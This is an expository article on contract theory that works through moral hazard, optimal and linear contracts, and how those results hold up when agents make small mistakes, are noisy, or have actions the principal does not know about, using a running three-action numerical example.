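# Contract design when the agent is not fully rational: how far optimal-contract results survive

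## The standard contract problem and what it assumes about the agent

Contract theory studies agreements between people who do not share the same information. In its standard model, a principal wants a job done and hires an agent to do it. She can see how the job turns out but not what the agent did, and since luck plays a part, a good result does not prove that he worked hard. Economists call this problem hidden action, or moral hazard. It arises almost anywhere people delegate. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), mentions the employee and the manager, the lawyer and the client, the doctor and the patient, and the chief executive and the board.

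The principal cannot pay for the action, so she pays for the outcome. A contract is a rule, fixed in advance, that sets what the agent receives for each outcome the principal can observe. The classical theory shows how to find the optimal contract, the one that gives her the most. It assumes that the agent understands the contract, knows the odds and picks exactly the action that pays him best. People rarely fit this description fully, and in recent decades economists, and lately computer scientists, have asked how much of the theory holds for agents who make mistakes, misjudge their chances, are loss-averse or are still learning. Following their answers requires knowing the classical model well enough to see where it uses each assumption.

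### The model

Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, set out a version that needs little more than arithmetic. The agent chooses from a list of actions. Action *i* costs him cᵢ in time, trouble or money, and one action costs nothing, so he can always do nothing. Action *i* leads to outcome *j* with probability qᵢⱼ. Outcome *j* brings the principal a reward rⱼ, and the contract promises the agent a payment tⱼ when it occurs.

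Both parties in this version are risk neutral, which means that they care only about averages. The average reward from action *i* is Rᵢ, the sum over outcomes of qᵢⱼrⱼ. The average payment is Tᵢ, the sum of qᵢⱼtⱼ. So if the agent takes action *i*,

- his payoff is Tᵢ − cᵢ;
- hers is Rᵢ − Tᵢ.

The two payoffs sum to Rᵢ − cᵢ, the surplus from the action, because the payment cancels. A contract therefore influences the size of the surplus, through the action the agent takes, and divides that surplus between him and the principal.

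Three conditions limit the contracts she can offer. The incentive constraint requires that the action she wants him to take, *i*, leave him at least as well off, net of its cost, as any alternative *k*: Tᵢ − cᵢ ≥ Tₖ − cₖ. The participation constraint requires the contract to be worth accepting, given what he could get elsewhere. Limited liability requires every payment to be zero or more, so she cannot fine him. In this version the participation constraint holds automatically, because an agent who can do nothing at no cost and never has to pay cannot end up below zero.

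The standard model assumes that when two actions give the agent exactly the same payoff, he chooses the one the principal prefers. Much of what follows depends on this assumption. Dütting and colleagues give the usual justification, that a tiny change in the payments would make him strictly prefer that action anyway.

Finding the optimal contract takes two steps. For each action, the principal works out the cheapest set of payments that would lead the agent to choose it. She then chooses the action with the largest Rᵢ − Tᵢ. The first step requires solving one linear program per action, which computers do quickly. A linear program minimises a weighted sum subject to constraints on other weighted sums. *An Analysis of the Principal-Agent Problem* (Grossman and Hart, 1983) introduced the two-step method to replace an older shortcut, the first-order approach, which checks only whether the agent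 would gain from a very small change in effort. James Mirrlees had shown that the shortcut is not valid in general.

For some actions the program has no solution, however much the principal is willing to pay. This happens when the agent could mix other actions and produce the same outcome probabilities at a lower average cost. Any payment rule based on outcomes then gives the agent the same expected utility from pay either way, so the agent prefers the mix.

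### A worked example

Dütting and colleagues use an example with three actions and three outcomes, which are worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal.

| | Chance of 0 | Chance of 1 | Chance of 7 | Cost to agent | Average reward | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Action 1 amounts to doing nothing. Action 2 is ordinary effort, and action 3 is harder work that raises the chance of the top outcome from one half to five sixths.

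Suppose the principal wants action 3. The agent must prefer it to action 2, so t₂/6 + 5t₃/6 − 2 must be at least t₂/2 + t₃/2 − 1. This simplifies to t₃ − t₂ ≥ 3, so the principal must pay at least 3 more for the top outcome than for the middle one. The cheapest way is to pay nothing for the middle outcome and 3 for the top. The average payment is then 5/6 × 3 = 2.5, and she keeps 6 − 2.5 = 3.5.

If she settles for action 2 instead, an average payment of 1 is enough to cover his cost, and she keeps 4 − 1 = 3. Action 1 needs no payment and earns her nothing. So the optimal contract pays (0, 0, 3) and is worth 3.5 to her.

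The agent gets 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 from action 3 and 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 from action 2. He is indifferent between them and chooses action 3, as the principal wants, only because of the tie-breaking convention. If he chose action 2, she would get 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, one unit less. Any optimal contract for an action that costs the agent something leaves him indifferent in this way. If every alternative were strictly worse for him, she could reduce all the payments slightly and he would still choose the action she wants, so the linear program lowers them until some alternative is equally good for him.

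Paying more for the wrong outcome can reduce the agent's effort. The contract (0, 1, 3) adds a payment of 1 for the middle outcome. Under it, action 2 gives the agent 1 and action 3 gives him only 2/3, so he takes action 2 and the principal is left with 2. He exerts less effort because the top payment now exceeds the middle one by only 2.

A simple alternative is a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share α of the reward. His payoffs from the three actions are then 0, 4α − 1 and 6α − 2, so he does nothing until the share reaches 1/4, then takes action 2, and switches to action 3 at 1/2. The principal's best share is therefore either 1/4 or 1/2, and both give her 3 (3/4 × 4 and 1/2 × 6), compared with 3.5 from the optimal contract. At a share of 1/2, the agent receives 0.5 for the middle outcome, so she has to raise the top payment to 3.5 to keep the difference of 3 between the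 two payments. This leaves him with an expected payoff of 1, twice what he gets under the optimal contract.

The shortfall is modest here, but with *n* actions the optimal contract can be worth up to *n* times as much as the best linear one. However, linear contracts give the best guarantee when the principal knows only some of the actions the agent could take.

Without limited liability, the principal could take the whole surplus of 4 by, in effect, selling the agent the project for 4 and letting him keep every reward. He would choose action 3 because it maximises the surplus, and he would break even. Holmström lists the risk-neutral agent among the cases in which the principal loses nothing from hidden action. But the sale would require the agent to pay her a net 4 after the worst outcome and 3 after the middle one, which limited liability forbids. The restriction therefore lowers her payoff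 by half a unit.

### Pay as evidence

The optimal contract pays only for the top outcome because that outcome is the best evidence of hard work. It is 5/3 times as likely under action 3 as under action 2, while the middle outcome is only a third as likely. These figures are likelihood ratios.

The same logic governs the version of the theory in which the agent dislikes risk. There the principal faces a trade-off, since pay that varies with results motivates him but also exposes him to luck, and she must compensate him for that. With two effort levels, low and high, Holmström's condition for the optimal payment s(x) after outcome x is

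1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ · [1 − p(x | low) / p(x | high)].

Here u′ is the value to the agent of a little more money, which falls as he gets richer, so a larger left-hand side means higher pay. The multipliers λ and μ measure how tightly the participation and incentive constraints bind. If there were no incentive problem, μ would be zero and he would get a flat wage. Otherwise his pay rises above that level after outcomes that are more likely under high effort and falls below it after outcomes that are less likely. This is surprising, as Holmström noted, because the principal already knows what the agent will do, since she designed the contract to make him do it, yet the best contract pays him as if she were inferring his effort from the outcome.

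The informativeness principle follows from this, as Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, and Steven Shavell, in the same year, established. An additional signal improves the contract if and only if it provides information about the agent's action beyond what the outcome provides. Holmström illustrates this with burglary insurance. If precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the thief takes, the policyholder should pay a fixed deductible after any break-in and the insurer should cover the rest. Once a break-in has happened, the size of the loss provides no information about precautions, so making the policyholder's share depend on it would only add risk. The principle can also justify paying an agent by comparison with others in the same line of work, because their results help to separate his effort from market conditions.

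Economists have often treated the informativeness principle as the most robust result in the field, but it has limits even when the agent is perfectly rational. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, point out that the original proof covers only small deviations by the agent. They imagine an employee who could do the right project, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a pet project. A record of his office hours helps to detect shirking, but it is worthless if he is tempted by the pet project, because he will be at his desk either way. They then prove that a signal has value in all but knife-edge cases if it helps to distinguish the intended action from every alternative.

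Limited liability creates another exception, which the same three economists describe in *Informativeness principle under limited liability* (2016). When a contract already pays zero, bad news cannot reduce the payment further. In the example above, a report that could only confirm the principal's suspicions after a middle outcome would therefore be useless to her.

The statistical logic can also produce strange contracts. If the economy alternates between good and bad times, a high result may mainly be evidence that times were good and the agent slacked, and the optimal contract then pays him less for it than for a lower result. Mirrlees found a more extreme case. When the noise in output follows a normal distribution and there is no limit on how badly off a penalty can make the agent, a principal can get as close as she likes to the ideal result by paying a flat wage with a severe penalty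 for extremely poor output. She can make the penalty rarer by making it harsher. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. It also shows how much the theory can assume about the agent, whose whole motivation comes from correctly weighing a tiny probability of disaster.

### What the agent has to get right

Holmström explains that in the standard model, the principal can predict what the agent will do without watching him because the two parties know each other's preferences and hold the same beliefs about how effort affects results. This prediction depends on several separate assumptions. Relaxing them one at a time in the running example, while keeping the contract (0, 0, 3), shows how much each one matters.

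- The agent has correct beliefs. Suppose he thinks that hard work brings the top outcome with probability 4/5, when the truth is 5/6. He then expects 2.4 − 2 = 0.4 from action 3 and chooses action 2.
- He optimises exactly. Since actions 2 and 3 pay him the same, the slightest slip or a tie broken the other way is enough to lose action 3.
- He has stable preferences, which do not shift with the way a payment looks or the date on which it arrives. If effort is immediate and he gives pay that comes later only nine tenths of its weight, action 3 is worth 0.25 to him and action 2 is worth 0.35.
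- The odds are known. Economists distinguish risk, where the probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where they are not. If hard work might bring the top outcome with any probability between 2/3 and 1, an agent who judges by the worst case expects nothing from action 3 and prefers action 2.
- The principal knows all of this about him. If hard work really costs him 2.1 and she believes it costs 2, he takes action 2.

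In each of these cases she gets 2.5 instead of the 3.5 she expected. None of the errors is large, except perhaps the ambiguity. Dütting and colleagues name reliance on perfect knowledge, together with sensitivity to small changes in the inputs, as a main shortcoming of optimal contracts.

The model also makes assumptions that concern the bargain more than the agent's mind. In lecture notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2017), the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and must honour it once the work is done. Research on imperfect agents mostly keeps these assumptions. Kőszegi (2014) observes in *Behavioral Contract Theory*, a survey of the field, that almost all applications change the agent's psychology in one respect and keep a fully rational, profit-maximising principal. The most common changes he finds are loss aversion, a bias towards the present, dislike of inequality and overconfidence.

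### Bounded rationality

Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in 1957 for falling short of the ideal. Two years earlier, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, he had described the "economic man" of traditional theory, who knows his environment, has settled preferences and can calculate which option is best. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in choices that are at all complex. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) traced the shortfall to people's lack of a full list of the alternatives, certainty about outside events, and the ability to work out consequences. He proposed satisficing in place of maximising. A person who satisfices sets a standard for what is good enough and takes the first option that meets it, as someone selling a house might accept the first offer above a price set in advance.

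According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry, satisficing means accepting any option close enough to the best, if one ignores the search process and holds the standard fixed. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (2025) uses a similar idea. The agent may take any action whose payoff to him is within a small margin δ of his maximum, and the principal plans for whichever of these actions is worst for her.

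Economists could answer Simon with Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that a theory need not be realistic as long as its predictions are good enough for the purpose. Friedman's example was the law of falling bodies, which ignores air resistance. Simon replied that the law works well only when air resistance hardly matters, and that its users have to know when that is. Similarly, a rational agent may be a good approximation for predicting that higher bonuses bring more effort, but a poor one for choosing a contract that leaves him only just willing to do what the principal wants.

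### What it means for a result to survive

Whether a classical result survives an imperfect agent can mean three things, and the answers often differ.

One is how much the principal loses if she keeps using the optimal contract she designed for a rational agent. This loss from reuse is her payoff from that contract with a rational agent minus her payoff from it with the agent she actually has. In the cases listed above, it is 3.5 − 2.5 = 1.

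The cost of robustness is how much the principal loses, relative to the same 3.5, if she knows about the imperfection and designs the best contract for it. If the agent breaks ties against her, she can raise the top payment from 3 to 3.03, so that he strictly prefers action 3 and she keeps 3.475. A smaller increase would also work, so the cost is as close to zero as she likes, although the loss from reuse is 1. If the agent thinks that hard work succeeds four times in five, she must raise the top payment to 3⅓, which leaves her about 3.22. The cost is then about 0.28, and the loss from reuse is still 1.

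The cost of robustness cannot exceed the loss from reuse, since the principal can always keep the old contract. But both can be negative. An agent who overrates his chances may accept a contract that is worth less to him than he thinks, and a principal who knows this can earn more from him than from a rational agent. Kőszegi calls contracts designed to profit from such mistakes exploitative.

The last sense in which a result can survive is that the contract keeps its form, and monetary comparisons may tell us little about that. Both repairs above keep the original form, a single payment for the top outcome, and change only the amount. Loss aversion can change the form. In a case Kőszegi works through, the informativeness principle implies three different wages, but the best contract for a loss-averse agent has only two. The form matters to anyone who uses the theory to judge existing contracts.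 As Chaigneau and colleagues note in their 2019 paper, researchers have tested whether executive pay is efficient by looking for informative signals that the contracts leave out. That test assumes the informativeness principle holds for the agent. If executives are loss averse, a contract that ignores some of the evidence may be the best one available.

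## Models of agents who make small mistakes

The optimal contract in the running example, (0, 0, 3), leaves the agent indifferent between ordinary effort and hard work, so the principal gets her payoff of 3.5 only if he breaks the tie in her favor. Several lines of research assume instead that the agent sometimes takes an action slightly worse for him than his best. They differ mainly in whether he takes the nearly best action that is worst for the principal, the one that is best for her, or a random one.

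### Planning for the worst

The most cautious model comes from Francesco Bacchiocchi, Jiarui Gan and three co-authors, who presented *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* at a machine-learning conference in 2025. They call an action a δ-best response if the agent's payoff from it is less than δ below the best he could get. In symbols, action *i* qualifies if

Tᵢ − cᵢ > maxₖ (Tₖ − cₖ) − δ.

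A contract guarantees the principal her payoff from the qualifying action that is worst for her. An optimal δ-robust contract maximizes this guarantee.

The model does not depend on why the agent appears to err. He may fail to work out which action pays best, or he may misread the contract. He may also choose optimally while the principal is wrong about his costs, in which case δ measures the principal's mistake.

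In the running example, ordinary effort is a δ-best response to the old contract for any δ above zero, so the principal is guaranteed only 2.5. Doing nothing gives the agent 0.5 less than his best action, so once δ exceeds 0.5 it is also a δ-best response, and the principal's guarantee drops to 0.

The principal can protect herself by paying for a safety margin. If the top payment is 3 + 3δ, hard work pays the agent exactly δ more than ordinary effort, which is enough to rule out ordinary effort. The principal then keeps 3.5 − 2.5δ, and no cheaper contract guarantees hard work.

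The principal can instead settle for ordinary effort and ensure only that the agent does not sit idle. A linear contract does this with a share of (1 + δ)/4, which makes ordinary effort worth δ to the agent. The principal then keeps at least 3 − δ, and more if the agent works hard. No linear contract guarantees her more for δ up to 1.

| Margin δ | Old contract (0, 0, 3) | Top payment of 3 + 3δ | Best linear contract | Best contract of any kind |
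|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 2.9 | 3.25 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.8 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 2.5 | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.44 |

The principal does equally well under the two approaches at δ = 1/3. Below that point, the principal does better by insisting on hard work. Above it, the safety margin costs too much, because ruling out ordinary effort costs the principal 2.5 per unit of δ, while ruling out idleness costs only 1.

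The linear contract has no advantage here, though. When the margin δ is between 1/3 and 1/2, a single payment of 2 + 2δ for the top outcome also guarantees 3 − δ, which is the most any contract can guarantee. The optimal contract therefore keeps its form at every margin in the table, and only the payment changes. It rises from 3 to 4, drops abruptly to 2.67 when the principal stops insisting on hard work, and then rises again. At a margin of exactly 0.5 the best payment is 3, so the old contract happens to be optimal.

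Simple contracts can also be vulnerable to small mistakes. With a rational agent, shares of 1/4 and 1/2 both earned the principal 3. At a share of 1/4, the agent is indifferent between ordinary effort and doing nothing, so the smallest mistake can leave the principal with 0. At 1/2, the agent is indifferent between ordinary effort and hard work, and a mistake still leaves the principal with 2.

### How much small mistakes can cost

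To state a general result, Bacchiocchi and colleagues measure money in units that keep every reward and cost between 0 and 1. Let OPT be the principal's payoff from the optimal contract with a rational agent, OPT(δ) the most she can guarantee herself against a margin of δ, and SW the largest surplus that any action produces. Then

OPT − 2√δ + δ ≤ OPT(δ) ≤ max{0, SW − δ}.

The lower bound comes from one adjustment that works for any contract. The principal moves each payment a fraction √δ of the way towards her reward for that outcome, so the payment for outcome *j* becomes (1 − √δ)tⱼ + √δ·rⱼ. The agent keeps his old pay and also receives a fraction √δ of the principal's profit under the old contract.

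Under the old contract, action *i* gives the agent a payoff of Uᵢ and the principal a payoff of Pᵢ. Under the new contract, he gets Uᵢ + √δ·Pᵢ and she gets (1 − √δ)Pᵢ. Let *i* be the optimal action he took under the old contract, and let *k* be any δ-best response to the new one.

1. He chose *i* under the old contract, so Uᵢ ≥ Uₖ.
2. Under the new contract *k* is less than δ below his best, so Uₖ + √δ·Pₖ > Uᵢ + √δ·Pᵢ − δ.
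3. Together these give √δ(Pᵢ − Pₖ) < δ, and therefore Pₖ > Pᵢ − √δ.
4. The principal keeps (1 − √δ)Pₖ, which is more than (1 − √δ)(Pᵢ − √δ) = Pᵢ − √δ·Pᵢ − √δ + δ. Since Pᵢ equals OPT, which is at most 1, she gets at least OPT − 2√δ + δ.

The square root comes from a trade-off. Giving the agent a share *s* of her profit costs the principal up to *s*. His mistakes can then cost her about δ/*s*, because he bears a share *s* of any damage he does. The sum is smallest when *s* = √δ.

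The upper bound has a shorter proof. The agent can always do nothing, which earns the principal nothing. To guarantee herself a positive payoff, she must ensure that doing nothing falls outside his margin, so his best action must leave him at least δ. The surplus is at most SW, so she keeps at most SW − δ.

Neither bound can be improved in general. The upper bound holds with equality when the agent has two free actions, one that always succeeds and one that always fails. For the lower bound, suppose the agent has many free actions whose chances of success are closely spaced up to 1. A rational agent who breaks ties in the principal's favour picks the action that always succeeds for no pay, so OPT is 1. An agent with a margin of δ who receives a share *s* of the reward may pick any action with a chance of failure below δ/*s*. The principal is left with about (1 − *s*)(1 − δ/*s*), and the best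 she can do is 1 − 2√δ + δ.

Because the bound on the principal's loss depends on the square root of δ, a small margin can cause a much larger loss. A margin of 0.01 of the largest reward can reduce the principal's payoff by up to 0.19 of that reward, though losses that large require many closely spaced actions. In the running example, dividing everything by 7 puts the rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and turns a margin of 0.1 into about 0.014. The bound then guarantees her only 1.93 in the original units, while the repair from the proof yields 3.08. A principal who knows the details of the problem can choose a top payment of 3.3 and get 3.25.

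Economists had already used the same device in other settings. Madarász and Prat (2017), in *Sellers with misspecified models*, studied a seller whose picture of buyers' preferences is slightly wrong. Even a tiny error can cause a large loss, and their remedy is to work out the best price list for the wrong model and then share some of the profit with the buyers. Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Locally robust contracts for moral hazard*, applied the idea to a principal who is slightly unsure how actions turn into output. They show that as her uncertainty shrinks, refunding a small fraction of the profit becomes essentially the best protection among all contract changes that ignore the details of the situation. In the example, the difference between 3.08 and 3.25 is the gain from using those details.

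### Finding the best robust contract

An optimal δ-robust contract seems hard to compute at first. Each action must either fall outside the agent's margin or harm the principal no more than the worst action she has already allowed for. With *n* actions, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign these conditions, which soon becomes too many to check one by one as *n* grows.

Bacchiocchi and colleagues get round this with an algorithm that first guesses the agent's true best response and the δ-best response that is worst for the principal. Let U be the agent's payoff from the first and P the principal's payoff from the second. Which condition is easier for any other action to meet depends only on whether its surplus, Rₐ − cₐ, is above or below U + P − δ. Actions with a lower surplus must fall outside the δ margin, and those with a higher surplus must give the principal at least P.

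Because the threshold is the same for every action, the algorithm can rank the actions by surplus and try each of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking where the threshold might fall. Each case is an ordinary linear program. There are *n*² possible pairs of guesses, so the number of programs grows roughly with the cube of *n*. For the running example it is at most 36.

Bacchiocchi and colleagues call this result perhaps surprising, because the corresponding problem in Stackelberg games is intractable. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, often a random mix of actions, and a follower responds after observing it. Security patrols are a common application. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023) proved in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* that when the follower may take any δ-best response, even closely approximating the leader's best strategy is NP-hard. No known method for NP-hard problems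 stays practical in all cases as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

A contract moves money from one party to the other, so the two parties' payoffs from any action add up to its surplus, whatever the contract. All the actions therefore have a common threshold. In a Stackelberg game, however, the leader's and the follower's payoffs need not have a fixed sum. Each follower action then divides the leader's options along a different line, and these lines can cut the options into exponentially many regions.

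Payments also make the principal's losses more predictable. A Stackelberg leader's loss depends on what Gan and colleagues call the inducibility gap, Δ, which is the largest margin by which she can make any chosen follower action his strict favourite. If δ is smaller than Δ, she loses at most δ/Δ, again with payoffs between 0 and 1. If δ is larger, a slight increase in it can make her payoff jump downwards. In a contract problem, the principal's payoff falls continuously as δ grows, whatever the gap, because she can always strengthen the agent's incentives by giving him some of her profit. However, her payoff can never exceed SW − δ, whereas a Stackelberg leader may do well even against a very careless follower.

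The algorithm requires every cost and probability as input. Bacchiocchi and colleagues offer a learning procedure for a principal who starts out knowing none of them. In each round she meets an agent whose type she cannot see, posts a contract with payments between 0 and 1, and observes only the outcome. She chooses from a grid of evenly spaced contracts, using a standard rule for repeated gambles that favours contracts that have done well or that she has seldom tried. The grid is good enough because a small change in the payments has the same effect as a slightly larger δ, and the profit-sharing repair limits how much she can lose from that increase.

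The principal's average shortfall against the best robust contract tends to zero, but slowly. With *m* outcomes, the total shortfall over T rounds grows roughly as T raised to the power 1 − 1/(2(m + 1)). With three outcomes the power is 7/8, so halving the average shortfall takes about 256 times as many rounds. No procedure can avoid a steep dependence on the number of outcomes.

### Mistakes that help the principal

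In *The Complexity of Contracts*, Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen use almost the same margin, but in the principal's favor. They call an action δ-incentive compatible if the agent loses at most δ by choosing it, and they assume he takes whichever such action the principal likes best. In the running example, she can then cut the top payment to 3 − 3δ. The agent works hard even though this leaves him δ worse off than ordinary effort would, and she keeps 3.5 + 2.5δ. At δ = 0.2, the top payment is 2.4, he just breaks even, and she takes the whole surplus of 4. The worst-case model with the same margin guarantees her only 3.

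The three authors support this optimism with behavioural evidence that employees sometimes put in more effort than the contract makes worthwhile, as a kind of gift to their employers. They also cite Gabriel Carroll's argument that an agent who knows which action the principal wants may take it, because finding a better one takes effort and deviating may feel uncomfortable.

Their other motive is computational. Suppose the agent sells *m* products and each may or may not sell. There are then 2ᵐ possible outcomes, too many to list when *m* is large, and finding the optimal contract is NP-hard even with three actions. If the number of actions is fixed and a small δ is allowed, an efficient algorithm finds a contract that earns at least as much as the exact optimum. If the number of actions is unlimited, even finding an approximately optimal contract is hard unless δ is fairly large. These results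 are consistent with the efficient algorithm for robust contracts, because that algorithm starts from a complete list of outcomes.

Dütting and colleagues show that a principal can convert a contract that relies on the agent's goodwill into one that does not by moving the payments a fraction √δ towards her rewards, the same repair as before. If the original contract earned her P, the new one earns her at least (1 − √δ)P − (√δ − δ) when the agent makes no mistakes. With payoffs between 0 and 1, a margin of δ can therefore raise her best payoff by at most 2√δ − δ, and in the worst case can lower it by at most the same amount.

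### Random mistakes

Quantal response models treat mistakes as partly random. The agent may take any action, but he takes better ones more often. In the common logit version, the probability of action *i* is proportional to exp(Uᵢ/μ), where Uᵢ is his payoff and μ measures the noise in the same units. He almost always takes his best action when μ is close to zero, choosing evenly among any that tie, and chooses almost uniformly at random when μ is very large.

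Under the old contract, the agent's payoffs are 0, 0.5 and 0.5. With a noise of 0.5, the three weights are 1, 2.72 and 2.72, so he does nothing with probability 0.16 and takes each of the other two actions with probability 0.42. The principal's expected payoff is 0.42 × 2.5 + 0.42 × 3.5, or about 2.53. The next table compares this with the best she can do by changing the top payment.

| Noise μ | Old contract | Best top payment | Payoff with that payment |
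|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.00 | 3.11 | 3.38 |
| 0.1 | 2.99 | 3.20 | 3.01 |
| 0.5 | 2.53 | 3.15 | 2.54 |
| 1 | 2.30 | 2.70 | 2.32 |

The loss from reuse starts at 0.5, half its value in the worst-case model, because the agent breaks the tie against the principal only half the time. Redesigning the contract recovers nearly all of the loss when the worst-case margin is small. With random noise, it recovers much of the loss at a noise level of 0.01 but almost none at 0.1 or above. An agent with a noise level of 0.5 hardly notices a payoff difference of 0.1 between two actions, and a difference big enough for him to notice costs the principal more than it brings in. At these higher noise levels, the contract that is optimal for a rational agent is therefore close to the best available, but the principal earns less than the theory predicts.

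Noise also narrows the gap between what the principal earns from complicated and simple contracts. At a noise level of 0.5, the best linear contract gives the agent a share of about 0.42 and earns the principal 2.44, only 0.1 less than the principal earns with the best payment for the top outcome. With a rational agent, the difference was 0.5.

In the last row of the table, incentives weaken because the best top payment falls below 3. In *Incentives for Boundedly Rational Agents*, Basov models an agent who gradually adjusts his behaviour toward higher payoffs, copies others and experiments, rather than computing a best action. The best contract for this agent also provides weaker incentives than the standard theory recommends, and it departs from the sufficient-statistic result, another name for the informativeness principle.

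### Which description fits people better

*Bounded Rationality in Principal-Agent Relationships* (Erlei 2017) reports six versions of a standard hidden-action laboratory experiment. Behaviour contradicted the standard theory in every version and every period. A logit model in which both parties' choices are partly random came much closer to what people did, and adding a concern for other people's payoffs did not improve the fit. The logit model failed for some principals, who seemed to pick contract terms because those terms stood out.

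This support is weaker than it sounds, because a noise model has a parameter that the researcher can adjust to the data and the standard theory has none. The experiment did not test the worst-case model, which makes no prediction about how often each action occurs. In some settings, agents also make few mistakes. In *Principals' principles when agents' actions are hidden*, Keser and Willinger (2000) ran a simple game in which subjects playing the agent tended to choose the action that paid them best, while the principals strayed from the theory.

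Both models also have awkward features. If δ is 0.5, the worst-case model treats an action that leaves the agent 0.49 short of his best payoff as no less likely than a tie, and one that leaves him 0.51 short as impossible. The logit model's predictions depend on how the researcher lists the actions. If "doing nothing" appears twice in the running example, as staying at home and as sitting idle at work, the predicted chance of idleness under the old contract rises from 16 to 27 per cent and the principal's expected payoff falls from 2.53 to 2.19, even though nothing about the agent has changed. Splitting an action in two does not change the worst case.

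The appropriate model depends on why the agent makes mistakes. An agent who is distracted or bad at arithmetic will err in both directions, so averages are a fair guide. But if the principal has misjudged the agent's costs, he will deviate in the same direction every time. If she believes hard work costs him 2 when it actually costs 2.1, a model with a little random noise would lead her to expect about 3 from the old contract. She instead gets 2.5 in every period, as the worst-case model predicts.

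If the agent's mistakes are small, a principal who cannot tell which model fits him may not need to choose between them. A top payment of 3.3, which is optimal for a worst-case margin of 0.1, guarantees her 3.25 against that margin. Against random noise of 0.5 it earns her 2.53, the same as the old contract. If the agent never makes mistakes, she gives up 0.25.

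## Models of principals who do not know what the agent can do

Planning for small mistakes protects a principal who has a complete list of the agent's actions, but her list may well have gaps. In *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, Carroll (2015) studied a principal who knows some of the agent's possible actions and has no idea what the others are. The agent is fully rational, in that he knows all his actions, understands the contract and takes whichever action pays him best.

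The principal knows some of the actions available to the agent. The agent may also have any number of others, each with any probability distribution over output and any cost of zero or more, and the principal does not try to guess how likely they are. She uses the worst-case criterion, judging a contract by its guarantee, which is the least it can earn her over all the sets of actions he might have. Carroll proved that a linear contract achieves the highest guarantee when both parties are risk neutral and the agent has limited liability.

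The theorem offers a possible explanation for an old puzzle: why many real contracts simply pay a percentage when textbook optimal contracts are often complicated. Holmström and Paul Milgrom suggested in 1987 that linear pay is popular because it is robust. They also suspected that no traditional model, in which the principal assigns probabilities to everything, could show this well.

### What a linear contract guarantees

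Suppose the principal pays a share α of the reward. Let U be the agent's assured payoff, the most he can get from the known actions.

1. Extra options cannot hurt a rational agent, so whatever he does, his payoff is at least U.
2. His payoff is his average pay minus his cost, and costs are never negative. His average pay is therefore also at least U.
3. For every α she pays him, the principal keeps 1 − α. Her average profit is therefore (1 − α)/α times his average pay, which makes it at least (1 − α)/α × U.

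In an example from Carroll's *Robust Incentives for Effort*, the principal knows of an action that produces 90 on average and costs the agent 10. If the agent gets a third of the output, he can expect at least 30 − 10 = 20 after costs, so his expected pay must be at least 20. The principal keeps twice what she pays him, so she can expect at least 40, even if he chooses an action she has never thought of.

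The principal cannot count on more than (1 − α)/α × U, because the agent might have a free action whose average reward is just above U/α. That action would pay him slightly more than U, so he would take it, and she would earn barely more than that bound.

If U comes from a known action with average reward R and cost c, the guarantee is (1 − α)(R − c/α). It is largest at α = √(c/R), where it equals (√R − √c)². In the running example, ordinary effort gives a guarantee of 1 at a share of 1/2. Hard work gives 1.07 at a share of about 0.58, so that share is best. If the agent has only the known actions, it works hard at this share and the principal keeps about 2.54 of the average reward of 6.

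| Contract | Payoff if there are no unknown actions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal contract (0, 0, 3) | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| Share of 1/4 | 3 | 0 |
| Share of 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| Share of 0.58 | 2.54 | 1.07 |

The share of 1/4 earns 3 when the principal's list is complete, but it guarantees nothing. At that share the agent's net payoff from the known actions is zero, so he can switch to an alternative that is only slightly better for him. A linear contract protects the principal only if it gives the agent a positive net payoff from a known action.

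Carroll warns against the common use of the theorem to justify considering only linear contracts when the principal is assumed to know everything. Economists often make this restriction because linear contracts are easy to work with, but the best share for a fully informed principal (1/4 or 1/2 in the table) generally differs from the best share for a principal who fears unknown actions.

### Why no other contract guarantees more

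The proof takes any contract and finds a linear one that guarantees at least as much. For example, plotting the payments of the old contract (0, 0, 3) against the rewards gives the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (7, 3). Every action the agent could have produces an average reward and an average payment, and this pair lies in the triangle formed by those points.

The known actions guarantee the agent 0.5, so he will not take an action whose average payment is lower. Among the remaining points in the triangle, the worst for the principal has an average payment of 0.5 and an average reward of 7/6, which leaves her 0.67. This point corresponds to a free action that produces the top outcome with probability 1/6 and nothing otherwise.

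This worst point lies on the triangle's edge from (0, 0) to (7, 3), along which the payment is 3/7 of the reward. If the principal uses this line as the contract, the middle outcome earns the agent 3/7 instead of nothing, and the other two payments stay the same. His assured payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.71, which he gets from ordinary effort. Along the line the principal keeps 4/3 times what she pays the agent, so her guarantee rises from 4/3 × 0.5 = 0.67 to 4/3 × 0.71 = 0.95. Choosing the best share raises it further, to 1.07.

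The same steps work for any contract that guarantees the principal a positive payoff. The worst point lies on the boundary of the region of possible averages, so a straight line, called a support line, passes through it with the whole region on one side. The line may include a fixed payment that the agent receives even when the reward is zero. This payment doesn't affect his choice of action, so the principal can drop it and keep the money.

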